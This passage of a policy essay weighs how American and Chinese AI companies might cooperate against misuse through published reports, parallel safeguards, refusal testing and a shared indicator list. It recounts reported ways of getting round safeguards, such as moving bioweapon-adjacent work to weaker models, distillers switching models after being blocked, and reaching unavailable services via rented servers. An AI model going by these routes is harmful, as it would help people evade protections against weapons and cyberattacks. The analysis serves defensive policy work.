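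There is some evidence that investigators use each other's publications. Anthropic relied partly on public reporting to link that Russian group to a known espionage operation, and Microsoft had already described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. But there is no well-documented case of a Chinese AI provider closing accounts because of an American report, and the reports' political content can't make that more likely. In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of illicit distillation, so an employee of Alibaba or Moonshot who wants the list of fraudulent domains has to get it from a report that accuses their own company. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers only Russian and Iranian propaganda, which a Chinese provider might not count as misuse. American companies could publish their indicators for fraud and ransomware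 separately, without mentioning China's government or its AI industry.

### Whether Chinese companies publish anything similar

No leading Chinese AI developer is known for publishing regular reports of this kind. CNCERT publishes accounts of cyberattacks, including some that it blames on the United States. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance created, publishes summaries of the covert influence networks it removes, so Chinese ownership does not rule out such reports. But TikTok operates outside mainland China, where the Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who publishes information about cyberattacks to follow state rules. A company there that described its users' crimes without official approval would be taking a risk.

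A Chinese provider could start by publishing reports on fraud, which Beijing is eager to fight. Even a yearly report on how scam compounds use Chinese models would help American companies recognise the same gangs. Until then, the Chinese side gets most of the benefit from publication, although American companies lose little more by having Chinese readers in addition to their existing ones.

### Adopting similar limits separately

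A criminal gang gains less by switching AI providers if the second provider refuses the same requests. Companies in each country could refuse such requests on their own, and their published plans already overlap on the most serious dangers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, or could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. Google DeepMind also sets thresholds for both weapons and hacking. In China, CNCERT led the drafting of a national AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025. It warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI makes cyberattacks easier. However, it mostly lists dangers and general precautions, and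 does not specify test results that would oblige a company to act.

A closer match is the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross, covering cyber, biological and chemical misuse. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that also works with American institutions, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The same essay reports that scientists from both countries met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines, one of which was using AI to develop weapons. These documents show that experts in the two countries can arrive at similar limits, but the documents do not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

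Both governments also check some AI systems before release. China makes companies register public chatbots before launch, mainly to check their answers. The United States reviews advanced models in a process that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls only nominally voluntary. Each government could add the same tests of whether a model helps users with hacking or weapons, without showing the other any results.

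### What limits do to misuse

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, such limits kept its stronger models out of a project but did not stop it. A researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly provided clerical help with data, study design and writing.

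Other requests are harder to classify. A user of a reseller service had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The project aimed to find viral genes that disable a host's defences and to show that removing one weakens the virus. That knowledge could help make a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and Anthropic's filter did not block the request. Two other users worked largely unhindered on toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot detect what such users intend and that providers should reserve the most powerful biology tools for people they have vetted. American and Chinese companies that wanted equivalent limits would therefore need similar checks on customers as well as similar filters.

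When only some companies adopt a limit, part of the misuse moves elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. All of these models are American, so the first gap to close may be within the United States, where companies can talk to each other through the Frontier Model Forum.

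### What outsiders can test

Anyone with accounts on an American and a Chinese AI service can check part of this without either provider handing over anything. Each month, a tester can send both services the same set of harmful requests and publish the share that each refuses. Keeping the requests secret stops companies from training their models to pass the test.

Refusals in testing are limited evidence of how well a provider prevents misuse. If a model refuses all of 100 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, a criminal who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Testers also can't see whether the provider has investigators, how long it keeps records, or whether it would close the account of someone who kept trying. They could learn a little about account closures by continuing until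 the provider banned them.

Someone testing a Chinese hosted service may unknowingly be testing another company's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It says that DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through outside coding tools. A tester whose harmful requests were forwarded could have credited Moonshot with Claude's safeguards. Testing downloaded weights, as CAISI did, avoids this problem but misses the service's own filters. It would be better to test both and investigate any large difference.

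Parallel limits do least for downloadable models, unless developers also leave dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with some hacking data.

### Fingerprints of child abuse images

Companies that distrust each other can still use the same list if a third party keeps it. The best working example is the lists of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images kept by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Trained analysts check the images, and companies receive only the fingerprints. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, makes fingerprints that still match after someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. When a user uploads a matching image, the company can remove it and, under American law, must report it to NCMEC, which passes the report to the police in the right country.

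TikTok is the clearest example of a Chinese-owned platform that takes part. It uses fingerprints from both organisations and sent NCMEC about 590,000 reports in 2023, before a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over its American app in January 2026. TikTok had to report what it found because it operated in the United States, so its participation is weak evidence of what a company in Beijing would do voluntarily. Chinese AI developers have been less involved. None was among the ten AI companies that joined a scheme led by the American non-profit Thorn in April 2024 and promised to keep child sexual abuse images out of their training data and products.

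Companies now use these lists to find copies of a known image without having a moderator look at each one. It is harder to say how far the lists have reduced abuse, because the number of reports mostly reflects how many copies are circulating and how hard companies look. The lists also miss any AI-generated image that an analyst has not yet seen.

### A shared list for AI misuse

A similar list for AI misuse could hold the fingerprints of criminals' e-mail addresses, malware and servers. It would work less well because a gang can open a new e-mail account in a minute, while an abuse image keeps its content as it spreads. Analysts can also recognise an abuse image by looking at it, but to judge an e-mail address they would need evidence from the company that submitted it.

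They would also have to keep political targets off the list. In 2021, Apple planned to compare users' photos with known abuse images, and critics warned that governments would add pictures they disliked. Apple replied that it would include an image only if child-safety groups in at least two countries had each supplied its fingerprint. It abandoned the plan the following year, but the rule was good. A list for AI misuse could require one American and one Chinese reviewer to approve each entry. An account would stay off the list if either reviewer suspected that it belonged to a dissident.

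In the gang's case, the American provider could submit its fingerprints on 1 March 2027, the day it closes the accounts. If the two reviewers took two days and the Chinese provider checked the list the next morning, it would find any matching accounts on 4 March, eleven days before the attack in Ohio.

A third party solves only some of the problems of direct sharing. It can hide which company made a report, keep a record of who sends false ones, and save American executives from having to contact a Chinese company such as Moonshot directly. But American export controls and Chinese data laws could still apply, and the third party's records would make it an attractive target for spies from both countries.

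### Which international body could do it

None of the main international AI bodies does this now.

| Body | Who belongs | What it is for | Could it handle a misuse report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes | Ten founders, including the US, UK, EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China | Research on how to test AI | No |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve as individuals | A yearly summary of the evidence | No, though it could cite published cases |
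| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Discussion among governments and others | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it in 2025 | Open to interested countries | Development, common rules and help for poorer countries | The proposal included no procedure for it |
| Singapore, as a neutral host | One government, on good terms with both | Whatever the two sides agreed | Its response team could receive one, but has no agreed role in passing it between providers |

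The network of institutes has the most relevant expertise. Its members have run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on whether AI agents could be made to leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. This work modestly improved their testing methods. In December 2025, China Focus notes, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China could conceivably join a group that compares measurements if the members wanted it to, but the network would still study models rather than pass on reports about criminals.

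Both countries can attend the UN bodies, but the General Assembly designed the panel and the dialogue to inform governments, not to run operations. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. It would be even less likely to send misuse reports to the new Chinese-led organisation that China proposed to base in Shanghai. It is fair to call all three symbolic on misuse. The UN panel could still help by collecting published cases from American and Chinese companies and identifying which dangers appear in both.

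Singapore is the most plausible host. It belongs to the network of institutes, and INTERPOL runs its cybercrime work from a centre there. In 2025 the government hosted a conference that produced a list of research priorities for AI safety, signed by 88 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers. The conference shows that a third country can bring the two sides together on research, where disagreements have few consequences. China Focus makes this claim without limiting it to research, but the essay admits that such work rarely reaches policymakers. For example, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced a glossary of AI terms as both countries use them, but there is no process for adopting its definitions in official American standards. A host in Singapore could quickly use the glossary in a report form.

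The host would have to start small. An office with a few American and Chinese staff could keep a list of ransomware and fraud indicators for a year, then publish how many entries had led a provider to close an account. If almost none had, the two countries would have lost little by trying.

### The EU, the UK and Russia

The European Union can set common limits without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because its AI Act covers any company that offers a model in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists hacking and chemical and biological weapons among these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, but the law still applies to any that offer models in Europe.

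Those developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and longer for most other harm. So the EU, unlike the bodies in the table, already has an office that could receive a report from an American or a Chinese provider. But the duty covers harm that has already happened, so a provider that bans a gang before the gang attacks anyone may not have to report anything. The AI Office also has no duty to warn the gang's next provider.

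Britain is more useful as a tester than as a go-between. Its AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3 with the Americans, but Beijing would find it hard to regard a British office as neutral because Britain has close intelligence ties with Washington. Britain's main contribution to a shared list would be the Internet Watch Foundation's experience of running one.

Russia matters less to the first two routes, since its companies do not make the leading models. Limits on American and Chinese services would restrict Russian criminals whether or not Moscow agreed, though some would still find ways to use them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but freelancers there used rented foreign servers to reach it and write software for attack drones. Russia could read published reports and attend UN meetings like any other country. Giving Russia access to a shared list would be unwise, because officials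 who protect a gang could tell the gang which of its accounts and servers to abandon.
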